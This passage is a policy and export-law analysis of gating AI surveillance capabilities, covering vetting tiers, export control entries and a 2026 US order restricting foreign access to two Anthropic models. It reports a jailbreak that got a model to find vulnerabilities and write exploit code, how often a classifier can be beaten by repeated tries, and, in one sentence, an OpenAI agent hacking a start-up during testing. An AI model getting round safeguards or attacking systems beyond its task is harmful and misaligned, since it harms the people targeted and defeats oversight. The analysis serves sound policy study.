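$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 2^{n}$$

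After one suspicious session, the chance is about 1 in 5,000, which is far too low to justify blocking anyone. It rises to 9 percent after ten sessions and 62 percent after fourteen. If the unit spreads the fourteen sessions evenly over seven accounts, the chance for each account is about 1 in 2,500. Identity checks would help even if they revealed nothing about intent, because they make it harder to open seven accounts.

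The sessions are not actually independent. A newsroom that spends two weeks on one leak would also produce fourteen suspicious sessions, and the formula would classify it as a probable surveillance unit. The company would also have to keep some record of everyone's document work, including that of people who never applied for a tier. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but a surveillance unit could spread its work over a longer period.

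Authorisation is a further difficulty. In cybersecurity, the owner of a computer system can agree to a test attack, and both Anthropic and OpenAI rely on that agreement. The people whom a security service watches have not agreed to it, so the nearest equivalent is a warrant. A company could ask for one, which would be a useful safeguard where courts are independent but much less useful where judges approve whatever the security service submits. The company might also be unable to check a secret order.

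The response to a flagged request would also need to change. Sending a hacking question to a weaker model withholds capability, because the stronger model is much better at hacking. But sorting letters in a widely spoken language doesn't need the strongest model, so a surveillance unit would hardly notice the switch. The company would have to refuse outright, which would make each mistaken flag worse for honest users. Wybitul's assurance that honest users lose nothing doesn't apply to triage either, because models currently translate and summarise letters for anyone, and a tier would mean refusing some of those requests.

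*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, suggests research on limiting a general model to specific defensive functions. A provider could similarly limit a document analysis tool to one task, such as finding requests for medical help in flood victims' messages for an aid agency. The provider would not have to judge the agency's intentions, but it would have to build many such tools, and customers would lose the flexibility of a general model.

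### Who decides whom to trust

Critics object that private companies are deciding who may use important technology. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. The current programmes give the companies wide discretion. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks. OpenAI once removed access from some individual Daybreak users because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised but told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's programme may reapply after seven days.

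The rules also favour large organisations in rich countries. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls, which a three-person human rights group may not have. Microsoft's rule against personal email addresses would exclude many freelance journalists. RUSI warns that countries outside the United States have the least say, and that exclusion encourages them to turn to open-weight models. In biology, CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, held a workshop with the World Health Organization's Africa office in Nairobi in March 2026. African participants asked that decisions about trusted users take account of local circumstances and that representative bodies oversee those decisions.

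Vetting also collects sensitive information. Applying for access to surveillance capabilities would require passports, selfies and descriptions of current work from the journalists and lawyers whom governments most want to watch. If the applicant list were stolen, it could be more useful to a secret police force than the restricted capability itself.

Shevlane responds to the complaint about private power by arguing that companies need not set the rules themselves. Governments could set them, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or independent civil society bodies could. Shevlane also proposes a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets which capabilities. This would suit university laboratories and other small developers that cannot run their own vetting.

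Shevlane also doubts that wider access spreads power more evenly. Even if anyone can buy handcuffs, only the police have the legal authority to make arrests. An employee can't use a workplace monitoring system to watch the boss. Giving everyone unrestricted access to a tool also gives them no say in how others use it. The argument is particularly strong for surveillance, because the state already holds phone records and intercepted calls. Shevlane suggests that structured access could even protect people from the powerful, if companies denied access to governments that wanted to use the technology for political repression.

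That protection depends on the company's willingness to refuse a government. Existing programmes do not disqualify governments. OpenAI has a separate Daybreak application for them, and Anthropic lists the evidence that a government red team should provide. An access programme for surveillance capabilities that did the same would admit many of the users it was meant to restrain, unless it also examined what law they operate under and whom they target.

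The other objections have partial answers. For applicants without access to the right certificates, Wybitul proposes manual approval in the meantime and working with regional authorities. NTI wants transparent and consistently applied criteria, which would at least give rejected users a basis for appeal. To limit what the company sees, Wybitul recommends monitoring systems that protect privacy. Anthropic is preparing an option that runs automated checks on prompts while they remain in the customer's own infrastructure. This would protect a newspaper's sources better than an ordinary log, but it would also suit an intelligence service that wanted no outsider to read its requests. Microsoft already lets approved customers modify the content filters and abuse monitoring on the OpenAI models it hosts.

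RUSI is most concerned that governments will capture the process. Without a common standard, each company negotiates its terms with governments alone, and a company that depends on government contracts or goodwill has little leverage to refuse. The order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can override a company's tiers. RUSI argues that a shared standard would make government pressure politically easier to resist, though it would not remove it.

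## Export control lists that name surveillance capabilities

Export law can let a state, rather than a company, decide whether to refuse a foreign government. The United States and the European Union already forbid their firms to sell several surveillance products to certain foreign buyers. Their control lists are the closest thing in law to a capability gate, because many entries name one technical function and don't restrict other trade. But legislators and officials wrote those entries for separate products, such as voice-matching machines, and a general model can do the same work without being one of the listed products.

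### How a control list works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the main American list for goods with both civilian and military or police uses. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online text of the regulation, gives each entry a code called an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Suppose a company wants to sell a foreign police force a machine that identifies people by voice. It has to go through five steps:

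1. Description: the company looks for an entry that fits the machine and finds ECCN 3A980. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. A D would mean software, and an E would mean technology, which is the know-how for developing, making or using an item.
2. Reason for control: for 3A980 this is crime control. Other entries cite national security or regional stability.
3. Destination: a chart of countries shows where that reason makes a licence necessary. For 3A980, this is most countries outside NATO.
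4. Exceptions: some entries let companies send low-value shipments without a licence, but 3A980 does not.
5. Licence: BIS reviews the application. According to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, BIS generally looks favourably on exports of crime-control items unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that someone will use them to abuse human rights.

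A product that fits no entry gets the label EAR99, and companies can usually export it without a licence. Rules called end-use controls may still require one because of who is buying the product or why. For example, the list doesn't restrict the sale of an ordinary database program abroad, but an end-use control could apply if the seller knows that a secret police force wants the program for tracking dissidents.

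In July 2020, BIS asked the public whether it should add new controls on surveillance technology. Eleven of the 22 commenters preferred end-use and end-user controls to new list entries. Exporters argued that the items are often widely available and have many uses, so a list entry would be hard to target and would soon be out of date. This is a good argument for software, but a company can compare a product with a technical description much more easily than it can investigate a customer. A political police force that describes itself as a violent crime unit may pass an end-use check, just as it may pass a company's vetting.

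### Voice prints and fingerprints

ECCN 3A980 covers voice-print identification and analysis equipment, along with components specially designed for it. The entry was in force on 12 August 2026. It contains no definition of a voice print, no minimum accuracy and no minimum number of stored voices.

ECCN 3D980 covers software specially designed for the development, production or use of the equipment in 3A980 and in the fingerprint entry, 3A981. ECCN 3E980 does the same for technology, or know-how. Whether software falls under 3D980 therefore depends on what counts as equipment under the other entries. This would have mattered little when voice matching needed a dedicated machine, but a laptop can now run SpeechBrain, so an exporter has to decide whether a laptop with a speaker recognition program on it is voice-print equipment. If it is, the program probably falls under 3D980; otherwise, perhaps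 neither the laptop nor the program needs a licence.

The free version of SpeechBrain is not controlled in any case, because US export rules generally do not apply to software that its developers have published for anyone to download. The list can therefore cover a matching program that a company sells to a police force but not the same program when a university gives it away.

ECCN 3A981 covers polygraphs, electronic monitoring devices for prisoners and automated fingerprint systems. BIS's *Fingerprint Analysis Equipment* explains that the fingerprint part covers entire systems that compare prints with a database of potentially millions, and the equipment configured to support them. This includes booking stations that capture suspects' prints, but not fingerprint readers on door locks or laptops. BIS also excludes general-purpose document scanners, even if the seller markets them for fingerprinting,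 unless someone has specially modified or configured them for it.

The BIS guidance separates identification from verification. Speaker recognition engineers do the same, so the distinction would also suit voices. It works for fingerprints because the two uses usually come in different products. The guidance is less clear about parts that both uses share. The same fingerprint sensor can go into a laptop, a door lock or a police scanner, depending on the buyer, and BIS recommends that its maker ask for an official classification. A general model poses the same problem, but with thousands of possible uses.

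### Software for analysing satellite images

On 6 January 2020, BIS added ECCN 0D521, which Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), a law firm's analysis, calls the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software. It applied to software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition program, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of measured points in space). BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) gives four further criteria, all of which the software had to meet:

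1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to create positive and negative examples.
2. It adjusts the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples so that they vary less.
3. It trains the network to detect the object from the positive and negative examples.
4. It uses the trained network to identify the object in other images, by matching the object's rotational pattern with that of the positive examples.

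Companies needed a licence to send such software to any country except Canada, and the only exception was for official use by the US government. A company in the United States also needed a licence to show the source code to most foreign employees, even one who had written it. The control did not cover the know-how for building the software.

The entry covered only software that met all four criteria, so it would no longer have applied if a developer had replaced the graphical interface with typed commands. Akin Gump pointed out that the rules did not define "geospatial", which could mean only pictures from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or could also include laser scans from cars and video from rooftop security cameras. The firm also suggested that most image-recognition software might match "rotational patterns".

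This entry would not cover a current general model that can count the trucks in a satellite photo, because the user just asks a question and nobody has to mark examples or train a network. The four criteria described how analysts automated the task in 2020, and a different method can now give a similar result.

BIS had put the software in a temporary category, which allows one year of control and up to two extensions of a year each. BIS can extend a control only if the US government has proposed it to the relevant international group, in this case the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 states agree on common control lists. The United States made its proposal within the first year. But because of the pandemic, the group did not formally meet in 2020 and did not have enough time to discuss the proposal in 2021. BIS extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022, the second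 time until 6 January 2023. Keeping it longer would have required a senior Commerce official to determine that this was in the national interest, and BIS to publish the decision.

eCFR still showed the entry in August 2026, with January 2023 as the date on which the software would become EAR99. The regulation's amendment history contains no later extension, so the control appears to have lapsed after three years.

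BIS had considered much broader controls in November 2018, when it asked for comments on 14 categories of emerging technology. Its examples of AI included speech processing and natural language processing, such as machine translation. A separate category for advanced surveillance named faceprint and voiceprint technologies. The notice did not control anything. In August 2026, the voice-print entry still applied to equipment. A control on machine translation would have had little chance of working even in 2018, since anyone could already use Google Translate.

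### Network surveillance and intrusion software

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in 2012 to control exports of equipment for intercepting mobile phone signals. In December 2013, they added systems that monitor internet traffic and tools for breaking into computers. All three were on the US export control list in August 2026.

The internet entry, 5A001.j, is the closest any of these lists comes to pattern-of-life inference. A system has to do five things to fall under it:

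- analyse traffic on a carrier-class network, such as a national internet backbone, at the level of individual applications;
- extract selected metadata and content, such as messages and attachments;
- index what it extracts;
- search it by "hard selectors", meaning personal details such as a name or phone number;
- map the relationships of a person or group.

General models can now map relationships, the last of these functions, without the other four. The operator who targeted Uyghurs in Syria had Claude map relationships from messages copied from chat groups, not tapped from a national backbone, so the entry would not have covered it. The entry also excludes systems specially designed for marketing, even though marketing companies collect much of the location data that governments buy.

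The controls on intrusion software caused more trouble. They define it as software designed to avoid detection by security tools, or to defeat a computer's protections, in order to extract or change data or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The drafters had spyware vendors in mind, and controlled the systems for creating, commanding and delivering intrusion software, along with the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself.

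Security researchers also write code that defeats protections, to prove that a flaw exists. When BIS proposed its version of the rule in 2015, researchers and technology companies objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign software maker about a flaw in its own product. BIS did not adopt the proposal. In 2017, the Wassenaar members agreed exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, and BIS published a US rule in October 2021. The current US text keeps both exemptions and excludes software updates that the owner or administrator of a computer has authorised. A further exception allows many cybersecurity exports without a licence.

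The American rule came eight years after the international agreement. The original definition described what the software does, which is often the same for attackers and defenders, so the drafters had to add exemptions based on purpose. They could exempt the reporting of software flaws because it is easy to recognise and has an obvious recipient. Legitimate uses of document triage would be harder to exempt because they range from a human rights lawyer sorting leaked police files to a town council sorting complaints.

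### The European Union's cyber-surveillance clause

The EU's dual-use regulation, in force since September 2021, controls exports both by list and by end use. The list includes the Wassenaar entries. Article 5 covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the list. A company needs a licence to export one if its national authority has told it that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the company's own checks reveal such a purpose, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

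This seems to suit general models, since nobody has to write a technical description of each capability in advance. But the regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed" to enable covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. European Commission guidelines published in October 2024 interpret this to mean that the product was developed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses.

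A chatbot that can also profile dissidents does not meet that test. The EU's clause could well cover a company that connected a general model to a phone-tapping system and sold the combination to a security service, because the company would have designed the combined product for surveillance. The clause probably does not cover the developer of the general model.

### The 2024 proposal on facial recognition

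In July 2024, BIS proposed adding facial recognition systems to the fingerprint entry, which it presented as a response to technologies "that can enable mass surveillance". The proposal's introduction describes the targets as systems specially designed for mass surveillance and scanning crowds, but the proposed entry uses only the term "facial recognition systems". Exclusions narrow that term by removing, for example, software that detects a face without identifying it and systems that unlock a phone or a door. A photo app that sorts family pictures by person fits neither of these exclusions, so it might have needed a licence.

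BIS also proposed to extend the software entry to "specially designed" programs that analyse and match "voice, fingerprints, or facial features for facial recognition". This would have helped close the gap in 3D980, because the new wording does not depend on separate equipment. But the phrase "for facial recognition" makes it unclear whether a program that matches only voices would count.

The same proposal contained an end-user control. Companies would need a licence to send any item on the control list, even one they could otherwise export freely, to police and security bodies in countries under a US arms embargo and in certain others, such as state sponsors of terrorism. The control would also cover contractors that do similar work, such as data centres and forensic laboratories, but not civilian fire and ambulance services. BIS would review each application and normally refuse it if there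 was an unacceptable risk of human rights abuses.

This end-user control also depended on the list, although end-user controls seem to suit general models better than list entries do. A police ministry could have bought an unlisted translation program without a licence unless BIS had specifically notified the seller or the public that one was required. BIS could have given such notice for a general model, but only after learning of the sale or identifying the buyer as a risk.

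The proposal received 17 comments. The University of California's *UC Comments in Response to 2024-16498* supported it and endorsed recommendations for clearer provisions on end users. Two years later, the control list of 12 August 2026 still did not mention facial recognition in either entry.

### Where "specially designed" breaks down

The phrase "specially designed" appears in most of these rules. US law applies a two-stage test for it, and exporters informally call the stages "catch" and "release". The first stage catches an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the function in the list entry. It also catches parts and software made for use with a listed item. The second stage releases some of these parts and programs, including certain general-purpose ones not made for any particular product.

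A voice-search system for police is not excluded at either stage of the test, because its developers built it to find one speaker among many. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-4o to process sound in general, and the model's weak ability to match voices is a by-product. No property of the model is peculiarly responsible for voice matching, so the test would probably not cover it.

An export control entry could cover parameters added to a general model even if it did not cover the model itself. For example, it could cover the parameters that Li and colleagues added to Qwen2.5-Omni for voice matching, because they have no other purpose. It could also cover a module that a developer trained separately, as Roland and colleagues did with virology. The developer could then export the rest of the model without the controlled capability. This is possible only if engineers can isolate the capability,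 because one that is spread throughout the model is not a separate item that lawyers can describe in a list.

In the United States, BIS's *Imposition of Foreign Policy Controls on Surreptitious Communications Intercepting Devices* (2006) covers devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, even if they also have innocent uses. Its examples include a transmitter disguised as a martini olive and a microphone hidden in a wristwatch, cufflink or cigarette pack. It does not cover the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although an eavesdropper could use one.

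This test depends on a product's main use, so it could cover a surveillance product that combines several ordinary programs. It would not cover a general model. As with the broadcaster's microphone, most people use a general model for something other than eavesdropping, and removing it from the market would hurt them more than it would hurt eavesdroppers.

Drafters could avoid the question of design by listing any software "capable of" the function, but this would catch far too much. They could also set a numerical threshold. ECCN 4E091, for example, lists the parameters of AI models trained with at least $10^{26}$ mathematical operations, unless the developer has published them. It was still listed in August 2026, although the Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that introduced it. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but it restricts the whole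 model. It also bears little relation to the three capabilities, since the best voice-matching software needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

### Drafting an entry for each capability

The following draft entries use "specially designed" and borrow what they can from existing rules.

| Capability | Draft entry: software specially designed to... | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
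| Speaker identification | search stored voices for the speaker in a recording, except to verify a claimed identity | A voice-search system built for police | GPT-4o, or SpeechBrain as a free download |
| Cross-lingual document triage | sort private messages in foreign languages by the writers' politics or religion | A product built to sort seized letters | A general model, or separate translation and search programs |
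| Pattern-of-life inference | work out a named person's home, routine and contacts from location or communications data | A phone-tracking platform built for a security service | A general model, or a short script written by the buyer |

If the wording were "capable of" instead, the first entry would cover the transcription service that labels up to four known speakers in a meeting. The second would cover practically every general model. The third would cover a spreadsheet, which an analyst can use to work out where a phone usually is at night.

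The voice entry is the easiest to improve, because researchers already have a standard way to measure the capability. The entry could apply only to software with an equal error rate below, say, 5 percent on the original VoxCeleb1 list. That would include ECAPA-TDNN and the specially trained version of Qwen, but leave out GPT-4o. The drafters could then drop "specially designed", as long as they kept the exclusion for verification.

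There are two drawbacks. A seller could offer software that compares only two recordings at a time, supposedly for verification, and the buyer could use a few lines of code to run it against a million stored voices. The exclusion would have to require a technical limit that the buyer cannot easily remove. Also, if a future general model fell below 5 percent as a by-product of better training, the whole model would need a licence. Its developer would have a strong reason to remove voice matching or make the model refuse it. The drafters might have wanted that, but it could make meeting transcription worse.

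No similar number would work for document triage. A threshold for translation quality or for documents per hour would cover the most useful commercial models, and the worst users could stay below it by processing the letters more slowly. In the draft entry, only the phrase about politics and religion separates surveillance from office work. But a seller can leave those topics out of the product and let the buyer type them in, so the entry would cover only vendors that build the purpose into the software.

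The entry for pattern-of-life inference is somewhat better, because a company that sells a complete tracking platform has to design it around people's locations and contacts. The drafters could limit the entry to systems that take data directly from phone networks, much as 5A001.j is limited to carrier-class networks. The entry would then not cover transport planners who use anonymous data, but it would also not cover platforms that use location data from brokers, or a general model that infers someone's routine from posts and photographs. If the drafters copied the exclusion for marketing from 5A001.j, a vendor could try to present its platform as an advertising tool.

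### Effects on sales and use

There is little evidence that surveillance export controls have reduced surveillance. The clearest effects are on individual companies. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, which then needed separate approval for each sale outside the EU. A new owner relaunched the company in 2019 as Memento Labs. FinFisher, a German competitor, became insolvent in 2022. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without the necessary licence. If the charges are correct, the licence requirement did not prevent that sale, though the investigation may have deterred other companies.

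Official figures mostly cover government actions rather than their effects. The Federal Register reports that by July 2024, BIS had restricted exports to 103 entities for human rights reasons, but it does not estimate how many of those entities went without the technology. BIS expected its facial recognition and end-user proposal to lead to fewer than 200 licence applications. It extended the satellite-image control for a third year without reporting how many licence applications it had received or refused.

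Even complete licensing records would not show how far export controls limit access to surveillance capabilities, because a refused buyer can look elsewhere. If a government refuses ten sales of a tracking platform and eight of the buyers get an equally good one from another country, only two have gone without the capability. China and Israel do not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, although Israel follows much of its list. To measure the effect of refusals, researchers would have to find out what the buyers used afterwards, which security services rarely disclose.

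General models make it even easier to build surveillance systems without a foreign vendor. The Malian platform Lakana 360 would fit at least two of the draft entries, those for voices and pattern-of-life inference, and a vendor selling it from abroad might have needed an export licence. But a consultant, probably based in Mali, developed it with Claude's help, so licensing officers had no shipment of a finished surveillance product to stop.

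## When export law was applied to a hosted model

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to require a licence before any foreigner could use two AI models, even though the models never left their developer's servers. The department was worried about one capability, hacking, but customers lost access to the models for every other purpose too.

### From the letter to the restoration

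Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those it employed.

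Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests reach a model through a customer's own software or automated agents. If an American and a Canadian engineer at a Texas company use the same internal tool, Anthropic may see only their employer's account.

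The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and revealed only minor, already known flaws.

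Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If these results are right, the reported jailbreak gave users no ability they couldn't get from other models, and the order could not keep foreigners from an ability that a Chinese model already offered. But Anthropic had an interest in this result, and it tested only the flaws in Amazon's report, so the same technique might unlock abilities that the tests did not cover.

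On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the letter allowed certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. It did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government could vet a short list of organisations, but a public release depended on safeguards that it doubted.

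The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

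A 99 percent block rate is weaker protection if users can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

According to Anthropic, the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. A hundred blocked requests from one account should also attract attention if the company monitors its users.

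### Whether remote use is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement starts at once, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, whereas Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China.

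Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two grounds. One is a rule against supplying military intelligence services in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Under Lutnick's order, that rule would have required even a Norwegian civilian to have a licence. The other is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which has no such list of countries. Neither ground establishes that using a model counts as exporting it.

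For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the concept of a deemed export. If a company in Boston gives controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in the same building, the law treats this as an export to India. BIS's rule on satellite-image software also applied this concept, requiring licences to show the source code to foreign employees. But a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and the lawyers doubted that any had been released to Fable 5's users.

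A user sends a prompt over the internet, Anthropic's computers run the model, and the user receives an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

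The government's best reply is probably that someone can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export. Distillation also takes far more questions than most customers ask, so it would better justify limiting bulk use than banning every foreign user.

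Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the order might control, and the legal case is different for each.

| What the order would control | Foreigners affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic employees who handle them | The weights never reach ordinary users |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Users who ask for them | The letter named the models, not any outputs |
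| Any use of the running model | Everyone | BIS has long treated remote use as a service |

The second reading is close to a capability gate, because a foreigner could use the model freely but could not get certain answers. Its legal basis is that export law controls information needed to develop or use a listed item, whether a person or a model supplies it. Instructions for building voice-print surveillance equipment might need a licence, because ECCN 3E980 covers that know-how. Oddly, a dossier on a cardinal would probably not need one, because it is a product of surveillance and does not explain how to make a controlled item.

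The government could have tried sanctions law instead, which already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, so it could still use the same legal theory in another letter.

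### The control list as an alternative

The department could in principle have classified the models under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Every developer could then have learned from the published entry what the government considered dangerous, whereas a confidential letter applied to only one company.

On paper, export law already had an entry for model weights, 4E091. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could not send the weights of models above the rule's computing threshold to countries such as China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could store them, and only in data centres with strict security.

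Legal writers disagree about how this rule ended. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, while Just Security and Harvard Law Review date the announcement to May 2025. Mayer Brown describes a policy of non-enforcement, which best fits the fact that the entry is still on the list.

Enforcing the rule would not have solved the department's problem, because users of a hosted model never receive the weights.

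Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead describe the worrying technical features under the temporary category it used for satellite-image software. This would come closer to regulating by capability, since BIS could, for example, list any model that exceeded a set score on a hacking test. But the entry would restrict the whole model, including its use for translation and spreadsheets, and BIS would still have to show that remote use was an export.

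### What the order implies for finer gates

Because of a concern about hacking, users lost access to everything the two models could do, including translation and programming. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If the government had been able to suspend only hacking requests, a hospital using Fable 5 to summarise patient records might not have noticed. The settlement also relied on a narrower control. Anthropic tightened the classifier for one capability, and the whole model then became available again.

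Fable 5 was released with safeguards meant specifically to withhold its hacking ability. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break them. The model had been on the market for three days when a report of a bypass persuaded the government to act. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, a sufficiently broad bypass would give the public all the hacking ability that the safeguards are meant to withhold. Putting that ability in a separate module, as Roland and colleagues did with virology, would have given the government a more reliable control, but hacking is hard to separate because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

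Anthropic concedes that no developer can currently make a model resist every jailbreak. A government that treated each one as a failure of the whole gate would therefore end up withdrawing every leading model, so it needs a way to distinguish minor bypasses from serious ones. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started drafting a common scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
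- how many different harmful tasks it unlocks;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

On the first criterion, a trick that made GPT-4o compare voices would score very low, because SpeechBrain is free and far more accurate. A trick that made a model link anonymous accounts would score higher, because older software almost never succeeded at this in the tests by Lermen and colleagues. It would be unreasonable to recall a general model over the voice trick, but the account-linking trick would at least need investigation.

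Anthropic also protects the gate with what it calls a safety margin: the classifier blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only those. For hacking, this mostly inconveniences programmers who are looking for flaws in their own code. A similar margin around document triage would block ordinary translations and summaries, so this method disrupts legitimate work much more for some capabilities than for others.

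The government may have had reasons for its June decision beyond a loss of confidence in the safeguard. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. At a House hearing in July, Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report about the role of Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global. If the earlier dispute with Anthropic influenced the decision, a better safeguard might not have prevented it.

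### A voluntary framework that may work like licensing

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set out a gentler procedure. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select those partners.

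The framework covers a model only if it is good enough at hacking, but the review can delay the release of the whole model. The framework would not cover a model that was exceptionally good at finding dissidents but poor at hacking.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government created a licensing system anyway. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The general release came only after the administration approved it, according to a report on 8 July. Lutnick likewise wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", the company's model, Search Engine Journal reported.

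The word "voluntary" is still accurate in one sense, because the executive order sets no penalty for declining. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) even warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers refuse to take part. But the disclaimer about licensing applies only to that section of the order and does not limit the Commerce Department's powers under export law. A developer that declines could still receive a letter like Anthropic's, so the critics are right that its choice is not entirely free.

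A licensing law normally has public criteria and a way to appeal. The administration finalised its framework around the start of August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed on 1 September to obtain the text and its legal basis. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

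Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters for intelligence work because a friendly country's intelligence service might depend on an American model that Washington could withhold.

Some critics object more to the procedure than to the power. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Shortly before the order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

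### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposals concern whole models or remote access in general, and would not create a licence for a single capability. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the bill as part of a push to let the government shut models down.

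The Remote Access Security Act is more relevant to surveillance. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. It would let BIS regulate remote access to items that export law already covers. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, although legislators may also propose a law to settle a doubt.

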